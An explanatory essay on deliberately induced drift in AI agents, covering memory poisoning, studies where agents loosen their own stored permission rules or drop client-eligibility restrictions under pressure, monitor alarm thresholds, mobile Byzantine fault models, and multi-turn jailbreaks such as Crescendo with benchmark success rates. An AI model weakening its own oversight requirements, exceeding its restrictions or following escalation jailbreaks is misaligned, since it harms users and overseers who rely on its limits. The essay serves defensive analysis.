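# Slow drift deliberately induced in AI agents, and whether it calls for the mobile adversary model

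## Agent memory, gradual change and fault models

Induced drift is a gradual change in an AI agent's behaviour that an attacker causes on purpose. An agent here is a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order, and uses each result to help choose the next action. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. An attacker who can influence those notes, the conversation or the material the agent reads may be able to change its behaviour in steps too small to attract attention.

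Engineers who build distributed systems have long worked on defences against intruders who take over some machines and later move to others. In their most severe model of such an intruder, the mobile adversary, every machine may be compromised at some time. Whether people who run AI agents should plan for something that severe depends on how agents remember, how monitors raise alarms and what computer scientists mean by a fault.

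### How an agent remembers

A language model on its own keeps nothing once a session ends. Persistent memory is a store that an agent writes to in one session and reads from in later ones, and it can be as simple as a text file of notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the store itself, a write function that turns material from the current session into an entry, and a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

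The cycle runs as follows. A request arrives. The software around the model searches the store for relevant entries and places them beside the request. The model picks an action on the basis of both, a tool carries the action out, and the outcome may go back into the store. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

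At step t the agent has an input x, a memory M and goals g. R retrieves entries from the memory, and the rule π (in practice the language model) yields the action a. U then updates the memory using the environment's feedback o and any reward signal r. Because each action depends on the memory and influences its next update, a single bad entry can affect the memory for many steps.

Besides adding entries, U usually merges duplicates, settles contradictions, deletes and summarises. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on three occasions, after which the store holds a general rule that the user prefers day, month, year. The rule is useful, but the user never stated it. Summaries can also lose information. In another of Du's examples, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and condenses its history several times in a week. A warning from the first day, never to call the production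 database directly, is kept in the first summary but gone by the third.

Dash and colleagues list four ways an entry gets written to an agent's memory. Someone may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The operator may have given it standing instructions to save whatever seems important. The system may automatically summarise a session when it ends or runs out of room. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model's judgement determines what the entry contains. Current systems also lack a robust way to track where an entry came from, so a month later a sentence from a stranger's web page can look just like one from the user. This leaves agents vulnerable to memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour.

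### A purchasing assistant over one year

An agent's memory can drift without an attacker. For example, an assistant that buys supplies for a small office might have a memory entry that requires it to ask the manager before spending more than £100. In the first week, printer cartridges cost £105, the manager approves them without much thought, and the assistant changes the limit to £105. If much the same happens every week, with the limit rising 5 per cent each time, it reaches about £1,260 after a year.

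Nobody decided that the assistant should spend twelve times as much without asking. A reviewer who compares each week's entry with the previous one finds a 5 per cent change, roughly what rising prices and a busy manager would produce anyway. The reviewer can see the full increase only by comparing the latest entry with a saved copy of the first week's.

### Drift with and without an attacker

The office has experienced natural drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody intends. If a supplier had arranged those purchases to push the limit up, the drift would be induced, but the entries in the store would be identical.

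*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes natural drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, and treats that number as an order of magnitude at best. Drift can be much faster. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary 24-turn conversations, with no attacker, through OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, using four language models. After each conversation, they checked the agent's stored files for changes. They used rules to rate the severity of the changes in each file from 0 to 3 on three counts: weaker requirements to ask permission, wider use of tools, and fewer checks on independent action. They averaged the three ratings,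 multiplied the average by 3 for core files such as long-term memory (2 or 1 for less influential files), and added up the results.

On that scale, one core file rated worst on every count scores 9. Routine conversations averaged between 3.90 and 6.66, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues also ran versions with one hostile item inserted. For three of the four models, the most damaging kind of insertion raised the average by less than one standard deviation.

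These scores probably run high. When seven people judged a sample of 40 edits, the scoring rules caught 87 per cent of those that a majority thought risky, but they also rated as serious many that people thought minor. The test conversations were not a random sample of office work, since one of the patterns used is called "confirmation erosion". Conversations developed from real chat logs scored lower, though still above zero. The score also measures only what the agent stored, not what it later did.

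That last gap matters because an agent can prepare to break a rule without going on to break it. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email performance updates to eligible clients. A manager sent six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of recipients, none of which lifted a restriction. In all fifteen runs with the eligibility rules written into its instructions, the agent still ran at least one search that dropped a rule, returning up to 213 ineligible people. It contacted ineligible people in only a few of those runs (two according to the paper's abstract, four according to its table of results). When the instructions left out the rules, it did so in thirteen runs. A monitor that watched only outgoing email would have missed the drift in most of the runs where the instructions included the rules.

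Drift can also pass from one agent to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from an original objective, and measures it in a stock-trading simulation by the share of the budget held in the wrong kind of stock. The experimenters built in pressure against the assigned goal, so the drift was not purely natural. The newer models tested, all from 2025 and since superseded, kept to the goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in its direction. A record of past drift was enough to cause more drift, and persistent memory is that kind of record.

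### Alarm thresholds

A monitor tracks a quantity, such as the size of a change in memory or the number of unusual tool calls, and reports a problem when that quantity reaches a set alarm threshold. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong, so the threshold has to sit above this variation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure the variation by running the same task many times with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory held fixed, and recording the spread. A threshold close to the spread produces false alarms, and raising it reduces them but lets more real attacks through.

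Gradual change makes the choice harder. In the purchasing example, an alarm set at a 10 per cent change from the previous week never sounds, while one that measures from the original entry sounds in the second week. But a good assistant ought to change over a year, as prices and staff change, so the second alarm will also flag much legitimate change.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on edits to an agent's memory. The first flagged text that a language model rated as improbable. It missed 90 to 96 per cent of the harmful edits and flagged 1 to 9 per cent of the harmless ones. For three of the four models, this is about as good as guessing, because edits that cause this kind of drift are fluent and look sensible. The second filter asked three language models specific questions about each edit, covering permissions, tools and autonomy, and took a majority vote. It missed only 4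 or 5 per cent of the harmful edits but flagged about half or more of the harmless ones.

If one edit in a hundred is harmful, then at GPT-5.4's error rates (4 per cent of harmful edits missed, 59 per cent of harmless edits flagged), about one alarm in sixty would be real. Xu and colleagues propose to mitigate this by asking the user to confirm doubtful edits, which works as long as the user keeps reading the questions.

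Better filters may improve the ratio, but part of the problem does not depend on them. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that reorders its priorities because the facts have changed can produce the same output as one that has misread its instructions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to separate legitimate learning from drift caused by an adversary as an open question in the field.

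### Byzantine faults, fixed and moving

In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine fault may keep running and behave in any way, including deceptively. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can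 split two loyal lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues proved that, unless messages carry signatures nobody can forge, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, which means that more than two-thirds must be loyal.

An agent with false entries in its memory clearly fits the definition, because it keeps running and answers promptly, but some of its answers serve someone else's interests.

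The classical theory assumes a fixed set of faulty components. If at most three of ten machines can be faulty, at least seven stay correct forever, even if nobody knows which. In a mobile model, the limit applies to each moment instead. An intruder may control three machines now and three others an hour later, and could reach all ten within four such periods. No process is therefore guaranteed to remain correct forever, as Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023) state in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults*. In their model, a machine runs its proper program again after the intruder leaves, possibly from corrupted data. *Optimal Self-Stabilizing Mobile Byzantine-Tolerant Regular Register with bounded timestamp* (2016) gives two reasons for preferring a moving set: a fixed set suits long-running systems poorly, and it doesn't account for people repairing machines.

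### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Planning for the worst has drawbacks. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, compare choosing a fault model to choosing car insurance. With too little cover, the system fails when conditions are worse than assumed, and with too much, its builders take on complexity they never needed. *Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Extended Version)* (2024) notes that in protocols that let machines agree, protection against worst-case adversaries typically requires more messages or more rounds of communication. Agents could also lose useful memories, because routinely returning them to an earlier state would erase good memories along with bad ones.

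Frank and colleagues prefer to measure how often faults actually occur. They cite processors at Google that silently compute wrong results, a real-life Byzantine fault, at a rate of about 0.01 per cent, compared with an annual failure rate of 4 per cent for ordinary server faults. The same approach seems to suit natural drift, because a defender can study its causes and count how often it happens. In one of Voroshilov's datasets, the agent dropped the marketing consent restriction in all fifteen runs, and a firm that knows this can add a check there. Natural drift has no opponent who picks the least-watched agent or waits for the week when the reviewer is on holiday, so a model that assumes one seems to provide far more protection than is needed.

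That objection may not hold when an attacker causes drift on purpose. He can choose the agent and the moment, and if he can guess the alarm threshold, he can try to stay below it. How often drift occurred when nobody was trying to cause it is then a poor guide to how often it will occur. Frank and colleagues observe that faults cluster and that attacks often compromise whole classes of machines together. This suggests that where many agents share one model or one store, assuming a limit of a few compromised components at a time could even be too optimistic.

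Still, malicious intent alone does not justify planning around a mobile adversary, because the model assumes an attacker with specific powers. The case for it depends on how many of those powers real attackers of AI agents have shown. The relevant evidence is how slowly they could change a target, how well the change stayed hidden, how long it lasted, and whether they could carry it from one agent to the next.

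## The mobile adversary and scheduled recovery of replicated servers

The mobile adversary comes from *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), a theoretical paper about computer viruses. The paper describes a network whose machines exchange messages and compute in synchronous rounds. In every round, an adversary with unlimited computing power injects viruses at a certain rate. At most a constant fraction of the machines can be infected in any one round, but over many rounds every machine may be infected at some point. Ostrovsky and Yung show that the network can still compute correctly if it does a polynomial factor of redundant work.

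The constant fraction also depends on the assumption that defenders detect infected machines as fast as the intruder infects new ones. Suppose an intruder infects three machines per round in a network of 100. If the defenders find and clean three per round, the number of infected machines stays level. If they find only two, it grows by one per round, and after 34 rounds the intruder holds more than a third of the network. Ostrovsky and Yung call their assumption reasonable in practice. It seems reasonable for a virus that leaves recognisable code behind, but less so for an intruder who deliberately stays below the alarm threshold.

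An intruder who moves between servers can do serious damage without controlling many at once. *Proactive Resilience* (Sousa, 2007), a doctoral thesis on systems that keep working despite intrusions, discusses CODEX, a service for storing secrets. CODEX splits its private key into shares and keeps one on each server, and anyone with f + 1 shares can rebuild the key. Its designers assume that nobody controls more than f servers at a time. But an intruder could copy a share from one server, lose control of that server, and move on to others until they had f + 1 shares. CODEX therefore replaces all the shares at intervals that can be as short as a few minutes. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so the intruder has to collect all f + 1 within one interval.

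### How many machines agreement needs when faults move

With a fixed set of f faulty machines, agreement requires more than 3f machines in total, as Lamport and colleagues proved for the Byzantine generals problem. When the faults move, machines that the intruder has left can also cause errors. The usual models keep the program in tamper-proof memory, so these machines run it correctly again, but their data may still be corrupted. Researchers call them "cured". If the intruder controls f machines in this round and controlled f different ones in the last, up to 2f machines may send incorrect messages.

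How much this costs depends on what the cured machines do, as Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016) show in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*. In approximate agreement, machines only have to settle on numbers that lie within a small distance of each other. For a widely used family of methods, an older result gives the number of machines needed when several kinds of fault occur together:

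$$n > 3a + 2s + b$$

Here a is the number of machines that may send different wrong values to different recipients, s is the number that send the same wrong value to everyone, and b is the number whose fault is obvious to all, for instance because they send nothing. The f machines the intruder controls always count towards a.

If a cured machine can detect that it was compromised, it can stay silent for a round, so b = f and the formula gives n > 4f. If it can't detect this but controls its own messages, it sends every machine the same value, which may be wrong, so s = f and n > 5f. If the intruder loaded the machine's outgoing messages before leaving, the machine acts like a compromised one for one more round, so a = 2f and n > 6f.

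The same three limits apply to exact agreement. The table's last column gives the largest number of compromised machines a network of 31 can tolerate under each assumption.

| Assumption about the faults | Machines needed | Needed for f = 10 | Tolerated by 31 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty set never changes | n > 3f | 31 | 10 |
| Faults move; a cured machine can tell and stays silent | n > 4f | 41 | 7 |
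| Faults move; a cured machine can't tell but controls what it sends | n > 5f | 51 | 6 |
| Faults move; a cured machine can't tell and misbehaves for one more round | n > 6f | 61 | 5 |

Garay first studied the case where a cured machine can detect that it has been cured, and needed n > 6f. Later work reduced this to n > 4f. For machines that can't detect this, *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network in the Presence of a Mobile Adversary* (Dowden, 2017) improved an earlier requirement of n > 18f to n > 6f and observed that n > 5f is necessary. Bonnet and colleagues then proved that 5f is the exact limit when cured machines control their messages.

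Agreement is also a weaker guarantee than it is with fixed faults. Dowden recalls an earlier proof that no protocol can guarantee agreement among all the machines that are free of the intruder in the final round, even if he controls only one at a time. Protocols therefore guarantee agreement only among machines he has never controlled, which means nothing is guaranteed once he has visited every machine. Dowden's own protocol gives a stronger guarantee under one extra condition. Machines take turns coordinating for two rounds each, and if any of them is free of the intruder throughout its turn, all the machines he does not currently control hold the same value from then on.

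Some tasks are impossible unless machines receive reliable information about their own past. One is reliable broadcast, which ensures that all correct machines receive the same message from a sender, even a dishonest one. In a 2023 paper, Bonomi and colleagues prove that it cannot be achieved under mobile faults without an oracle, a component that reports on a machine's failure state. They solve a closely related problem by giving each machine a signal marking exactly when its compromise began and ended, but few real intrusions come with such a signal.

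Dowden notes that fewer machines, n > 3f, are enough if no new machine can fail until the recovered ones have caught up with the current state of the computation. Practical systems can aim for this by counting a machine as faulty until its recovery is complete.

### Restoring servers on a timer

Castro and Liskov (2000) took that approach in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* and built a working file server. It runs on several replicas, servers that each keep a full copy of the data and carry out every request. With n = 3f + 1 replicas, the service tolerates f faulty ones. Their experiments used four replicas, so the service could tolerate one faulty replica.

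A client sends a request to the primary replica, which gives the request a sequence number. The replicas then exchange two rounds of messages to confirm the number, and each carries out the request only after 2f + 1 of them have committed to it. Any two groups of that size among the 3f + 1 replicas overlap in at least f + 1 replicas, because (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one in the overlap is correct, and a correct replica never backs two different requests for the same number. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of those must be correct.

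Without recovery, f limits the number of replicas that can fail over the whole life of the system, and an intruder may exceed it given enough years. Castro and Liskov therefore added proactive recovery, which restores every replica on a schedule, whether or not anyone has detected a problem. They avoided relying on detection because a faulty replica may appear to behave properly, and an intruder could compromise a third of the replicas before anyone reacted. Their system therefore does not need Ostrovsky and Yung's assumption that detection keeps pace with infection, but scheduled recovery must keep pace instead.

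Recovery begins when a hardware timer, the watchdog, interrupts the replica and hands control to a small monitor program in read-only memory. The monitor saves the replica's data to disk and reboots the replica with a correct copy of the operating system and the service, which removes any program the intruder left behind. The replica then replaces the keys that authenticate its messages, because an intruder who copied the old ones could go on impersonating the replica after losing control of it.

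The data need more care, because most replicas that the timer selects are healthy, and wiping a healthy one could cause the failure that takes the system over its limit. So the replica keeps its data and goes on working while it checks them. The data form a tree, with 4-kilobyte pages at the bottom and increasingly large groups of pages above. Each page and each group has a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The replica requests the digest of the whole tree from the others, accepts it once f + 1 of them agree, and then compares digests down the tree. It keeps its own copy of any part whose digest matches, and fetches any page whose digest doesn't match from another replica, checking the new page against the digest.

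The restored replica ends up with the group's current data instead of an old backup, so no recent work is lost. For the same reason, recovery does not undo a harmful request from an authorised client, because every correct replica carried that request out. Castro and Liskov guarantee that the group behaves like a single machine that handles requests one at a time, but this does not cover whether the requests were good.

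### The window of vulnerability

With recovery, the system tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within the window of vulnerability. This is the period within which the number of compromised components must stay below the limit. Castro and Liskov's longer account, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), defines its length as

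$$T_v = 2T_k + T_r$$

T_k is the longest time a correct machine goes without changing its keys, and T_r is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery.

The first term, 2T_k, accounts for messages that a compromised replica sent before it recovered, which other replicas may still use as evidence. Replicas reject messages authenticated with old keys, so the evidence for any one decision spans at most 2T_k. (The limit would be T_k without an exception that applies while the replicas are changing to a new primary.) The second term, T_r, is needed because a replica that was faulty during that period may have failed up to T_r before the period began. If at most f replicas fail over the two periods combined, no decision rests on bad messages from more than f replicas.

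Castro and Liskov measured how small they could make the window in practice. They ran a standard benchmark that imitates software development, with file systems of 205 megabytes and one gigabyte, and changed keys every 15 seconds. They recovered the four replicas one at a time, so the timer had to allow for four recoveries in a row.

| Test | Longest recovery | Timer period | Window | Slowdown from recoveries |
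|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB, 30-second reboot | 43 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 1 GB, 30-second reboot | 144 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2% |
| 205 MB, 1-second reboot | 13 seconds | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 27% |

In each test, the window is the timer period plus 30 seconds, which is twice the interval between key changes. Castro and Liskov give its normal range as 2 to 10 minutes. With the larger file system, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds, so a service with much more data would need a longer window or a faster way to check it.

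These figures describe favourable conditions. The experimenters simulated the protective hardware in software and imitated reboots by making replicas sleep for 1 or 30 seconds. They state that the window is this small when the load is normal and the intruder has not corrupted the replicas' data. A replica with a lot of damaged data takes longer to recover because it has more to fetch.

### What recovery depends on

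The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Replicas must be deterministic. They start in the same state, and the same request must always produce the same result, or the comparison of answers and digests breaks down. (AI agents, whose output varies from run to run, do not obviously meet this condition.)
- The intruder must not be able to extract a replica's private key. Castro and Liskov keep it in a separate security chip that signs messages without revealing the key.
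- Some memory must be read-only. It holds the monitor program and the other replicas' public keys, and nobody should be able to change it without physical access to the machine.
- The watchdog timer must keep its rate, again unless someone has physical access.
- Failures must not be strongly correlated.

The last condition is the hardest to obtain ready-made. If all the replicas run the same software with the same flaw, an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest. Castro and Liskov concede that replication is not useful when failures are strongly correlated. The chance that failures exceed the limit may then be no lower than the chance of a single failure. They recommend that different people administer the replicas, in different places, with different operating systems and independently written versions of the service.

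Even identical replicas benefit somewhat from recovery. Castro and Liskov say it helps with software that degrades with age, for example through memory leaks, and against attacks that take longer than the window to succeed. If every server is restored within ten minutes, an intruder who needs a day to break into each one will make little progress. But an intruder who needs only a second to break in can retake each server as soon as it comes back, because the restored software has the same flaw. Castro and Liskov suggest installing a differently randomised version of the software at each recovery, so that the intruder has only a limited time to break each version.

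### An example with 31 servers

Suppose a service runs on 31 servers and works correctly as long as an intruder controls no more than 10 of them at once. The intruder takes over one new server every two days. Nobody detects him, but restoring a server always removes him from it.

If the operators restore each server every 14 days, the intruder does best to break into servers that have just been restored, because he then keeps each one for the full 14 days. He takes seven in that time, but loses the first when he takes the eighth, so he never holds more than about seven. Over a year he successfully breaks into servers about 180 times, nearly six times per server, and the service keeps working correctly.

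If the operators restore each server every 30 days, the adversary can hold 15 at once, and the guarantee fails. He reaches his eleventh server 20 days after his first, ten days before he loses any.

The problem would not show up if the intruder picked servers at random, because he would then keep each one for only half the period on average. He would hold about 3.5 servers at a time under the 14-day schedule and 7.5 under the 30-day schedule, both below 10. A defender who had only seen random failures might well choose the monthly schedule to save half the work.

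The 14-day schedule is too slow if the intruder can take one server a day, because he could then hold 14 at once. The operators would have to restore every server within 10 days to keep him to 10. No schedule measured in days would be fast enough if a flaw let him take all 31 servers in one afternoon.

### When recovery runs late

An intruder who can't work faster may try to slow the recovery of servers instead. If he stretched the 14-day cycle to 24 days, he would hold 12 servers at his old pace. Castro and Liskov admit they cannot guarantee any limit on the window during a denial-of-service attack, since a recovering replica needs messages from the others and the attack delays them. They propose that replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long. The administrator can then block client requests until recovery finishes, which interrupts the service but keeps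 it from giving wrong answers.

Sousa argues that the watchdog ensures only that recovery starts on time. Recovery then runs as an ordinary task on an ordinary network, with no limit on how long it takes. In the worst case, the "small" window lasts as long as the system, and the guarantee is no stronger than it would be without recovery. The alert may also fail, because an intruder who can interfere with a machine's clock may stop the machine from registering the delay.

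*On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) expresses the general problem as a comparison of two times: T_exec, how long the system runs, and T_exh, how long it takes until more than f machines have failed. The system is certain never to have more than f failed machines while it runs only if T_exec < T_exh in every possible run. In an asynchronous system, where messages and computations may take any amount of time, T_exec has no upper limit, so no design can guarantee the inequality if T_exh has one. Regular recovery is meant to keep pushing T_exh back, but it can't do so reliably if it may itself take any amount of time.

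Sousa accepts that asynchronous systems have nonetheless run successfully for years, because accidental failures happen at random and engineers can leave a comfortable margin. As with induced drift, that margin may not hold against an attacker who chooses when failures and delays occur.

The remedy is to build the system in two parts. The service itself can run without timing guarantees, while recovery runs on a protected subsystem with known limits on processing time, clock error and message delay. Sousa proves that the number of compromised machines then stays within f if

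$$T_P + T_D + T_\pi < T_{exh}$$

T_P is the longest gap between the starts of successive recovery rounds, T_D is the longest that a round takes once every machine has joined it, and T_π is the longest delay between the first machine joining and the last. In the example, the intruder needs 20 days to get from the first server to the eleventh, so the whole cycle must take less than 20 days. A 14-day schedule leaves nearly six days for recovery and any delay. Sousa built a prototype that protects a shared secret in this way, and reports that it can withstand any number of intrusions if they come no faster than one per second.

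Recovery also takes machines out of service. Sousa calculates that a system needs 3f + 2k + 1 replicas to remain available if up to k of them recover at once. For f = 1 and k = 1, that is six replicas, whereas Castro and Liskov used four. The 31 servers are also slightly too few, because f = 10 and k = 1 require 33. In Sousa's simulations, earlier designs with only 3f + 1 replicas were unavailable for long periods in several realistic situations, especially when recovery was slow or the attacker was nearly as strong as the designers had assumed.

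Detection can supplement scheduled recovery. In *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* (2007), Sousa, Bessani and colleagues keep the schedule but also let correct replicas trigger the recovery of any replica that they detect or suspect to be compromised. This can remove a detected intruder early, while the schedule still removes one who stays hidden. But the schedule depends on an estimate of how fast an intruder can compromise new machines. Sousa considers the problem of a faster attacker than assumed fundamentally unsolvable, and recommends varied software and trusted components to make it less likely.

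## Crescendo and escalation within one conversation

The simplest published form of induced drift is multi-turn escalation, in which a user moves a chatbot towards something it would otherwise refuse through a series of requests that each look acceptable. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The whole process fits into a single conversation, while an intruder who moves between servers may need days or weeks.

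*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack that escalates within one conversation. Crescendo is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the chat. They open with a harmless question on a related subject, then build on the model's own replies until it produces what it would have refused at the start.

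The three researchers, all at Microsoft, first tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4 and versions of Gemini, Claude and LLaMA. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system with at most four attempts per task, although a filter caught the finished output in two of those 69.

In an automated test of Crescendo, GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages for 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, with ten runs per request and up to ten turns per run. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, averaged 56.2 per cent against GPT-4 and 82.6 per cent against Gemini Pro. The best of four rival methods averaged 40.0 and 42.4 per cent. Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten runs for 98 per cent of the requests on GPT-4 and for all of them on Gemini Pro. Success within ten runs is closer to the threat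 a defender faces, because an attacker who fails can start again.

Crescendo escalates gradually but quickly, and most tasks took fewer than five turns. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) later ran 7,525 Crescendo conversations against four other models, and the successful ones averaged 3.3 turns. This kind of change takes a few minutes, whereas the purchasing assistant's limit drifted over a year.

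### Why checking single messages is not enough

Many safety filters score each message separately and flag any whose score reaches a threshold. In an escalating conversation, every message can stay below that threshold. If the operator lowers it to catch the early messages, the filter will also flag many ordinary questions from students, journalists and novelists, because the early messages resemble them.

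How a model responds to a message also depends on what came before it. Russinovich and colleagues measured this on LLaMA-2 70b, where the mild goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They used the likely first word of the model's reply to estimate the probability that it would comply with the last of three questions. The estimate was 99.9 per cent after the full conversation and 17.3 per cent when they left out the first question. A filter that reads only the last question receives the same text in both cases.

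Defences inside the model can have the same weakness. Circuit breakers, for example, interfere with a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8 per cent, but Crescendo still succeeded.

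### What MT-JailBench found

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, counted 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods by August 2026. The methods' reported success rates are hard to compare because each inventor chose how many attempts to allow and what to count as success. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five methods on the same 159 harmful requests. It split each attack into interchangeable parts: the overall strategy, the writing of each message, the rewording of failed messages, the rules for retrying or restarting, and the judge that decides whether the attack worked.

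The table compares two sets of conditions. Under the original conditions, each method had up to 50 exchanges with the model, and its own judge decided whether it had succeeded. Under the strict conditions, each method had 10 exchanges and no restarts, and three judges had to agree that it had succeeded.

| Method | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, strict | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
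| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Chain of Attack looked like the best method under the original conditions, but it fell behind both Crescendo and X-Teaming when the methods were tested under the same conditions. Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its measured success because of how the judges scored it. Crescendo, the oldest of the five methods, held up best.

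Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time with parts from the other methods. The writing of the messages mattered most, while rewording and retry rules had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the model's previous reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. This may explain why those two did best. Small steps do not seem to be enough by themselves, since Foot-in-the-Door also takes small steps and came last on both models in the table.

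Newer models resist better, but unevenly. The next table shows some of the benchmark's 21 models, tested with a fixed budget and one judge. The last column gives the highest rate among Crescendo, X-Teaming and a hybrid that Zhang and colleagues built from the strongest parts.

| Model | Crescendo | Highest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 38.7% |
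| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% | 99.4% |

For the commercial models, these rates may reflect the company's filters as well as the model. Most of the models already have successors, whose rates may differ. Still, an attack published in early 2024 worked on between a fifth and two-thirds of requests to leading models released in late 2025.

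### Small steps or simply more attempts?

A multi-turn attack sends more messages than a single request, so some of its success could come from persistence. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reported large differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but it ran each prompt only once and cautioned that random variation could affect the size of the gap. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks grows with the number of turns. However, it grouped conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so the groups with more turns may simply contain requests that are harder to get through in one message.

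Li and colleagues tested persistence directly, using the Foot-in-the-Door method. They asked four models for the same harmful content in three ways: once, repeatedly with minor rewording, and by gradual escalation over a conversation of similar length.

| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
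| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

They also compared conversations of equal length whose preparatory questions either became steadily more sensitive or stayed at a low level. On Llama-3, the escalating questions succeeded in 82 per cent of cases and the level ones in 46 per cent. Escalation made no difference on two older Vicuna models. It therefore seems to help most against models that resist better, though the evidence comes from only seven models, all now old.

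The repeated requests were not fresh attempts, however. They stayed in one conversation, where the model's earlier refusals remained in view and may have made further refusals more likely. Suppose instead that each attempt on GPT-4o started a new conversation and had an independent 12 per cent chance. Ten attempts would then succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$$

which is about the same as escalation achieved. On the other hand, if GPT-4o always complies with 12 per cent of the requests and never with the rest, ten fresh attempts are no better than one. The true figure probably lies somewhere between 12 and 72 per cent, and this experiment can't say where.

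The original Crescendo paper comes closer to a test with fresh attempts. It compares Crescendo with other methods, including many-shot jailbreaking, which puts everything into one long message. Over ten runs on GPT-4, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded at least once for 86 per cent of the requests, and Crescendo for 98 per cent. Their average success rates were further apart, at 37.0 and 56.2 per cent. Each Crescendo run could also use ten turns and several retries, so the two methods did not have equal numbers of messages.

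The choice of judge matters here too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent when three judges had to agree, even with its original budget. If the judge in Li and colleagues' experiment was similarly lenient, their 71 per cent is too high. Escalation probably adds something beyond persistence, but how much is uncertain. A defender should both limit how often a user can try again and look for gradual change.

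### Detectors that read the whole conversation

If the evidence is spread over several messages, the obvious remedy is to read them together. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 98,626 conversations. It condenses each message into a list of numbers, looks for patterns across those lists, and can return to individual words for detail. On a separate set of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, caught 78.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent.

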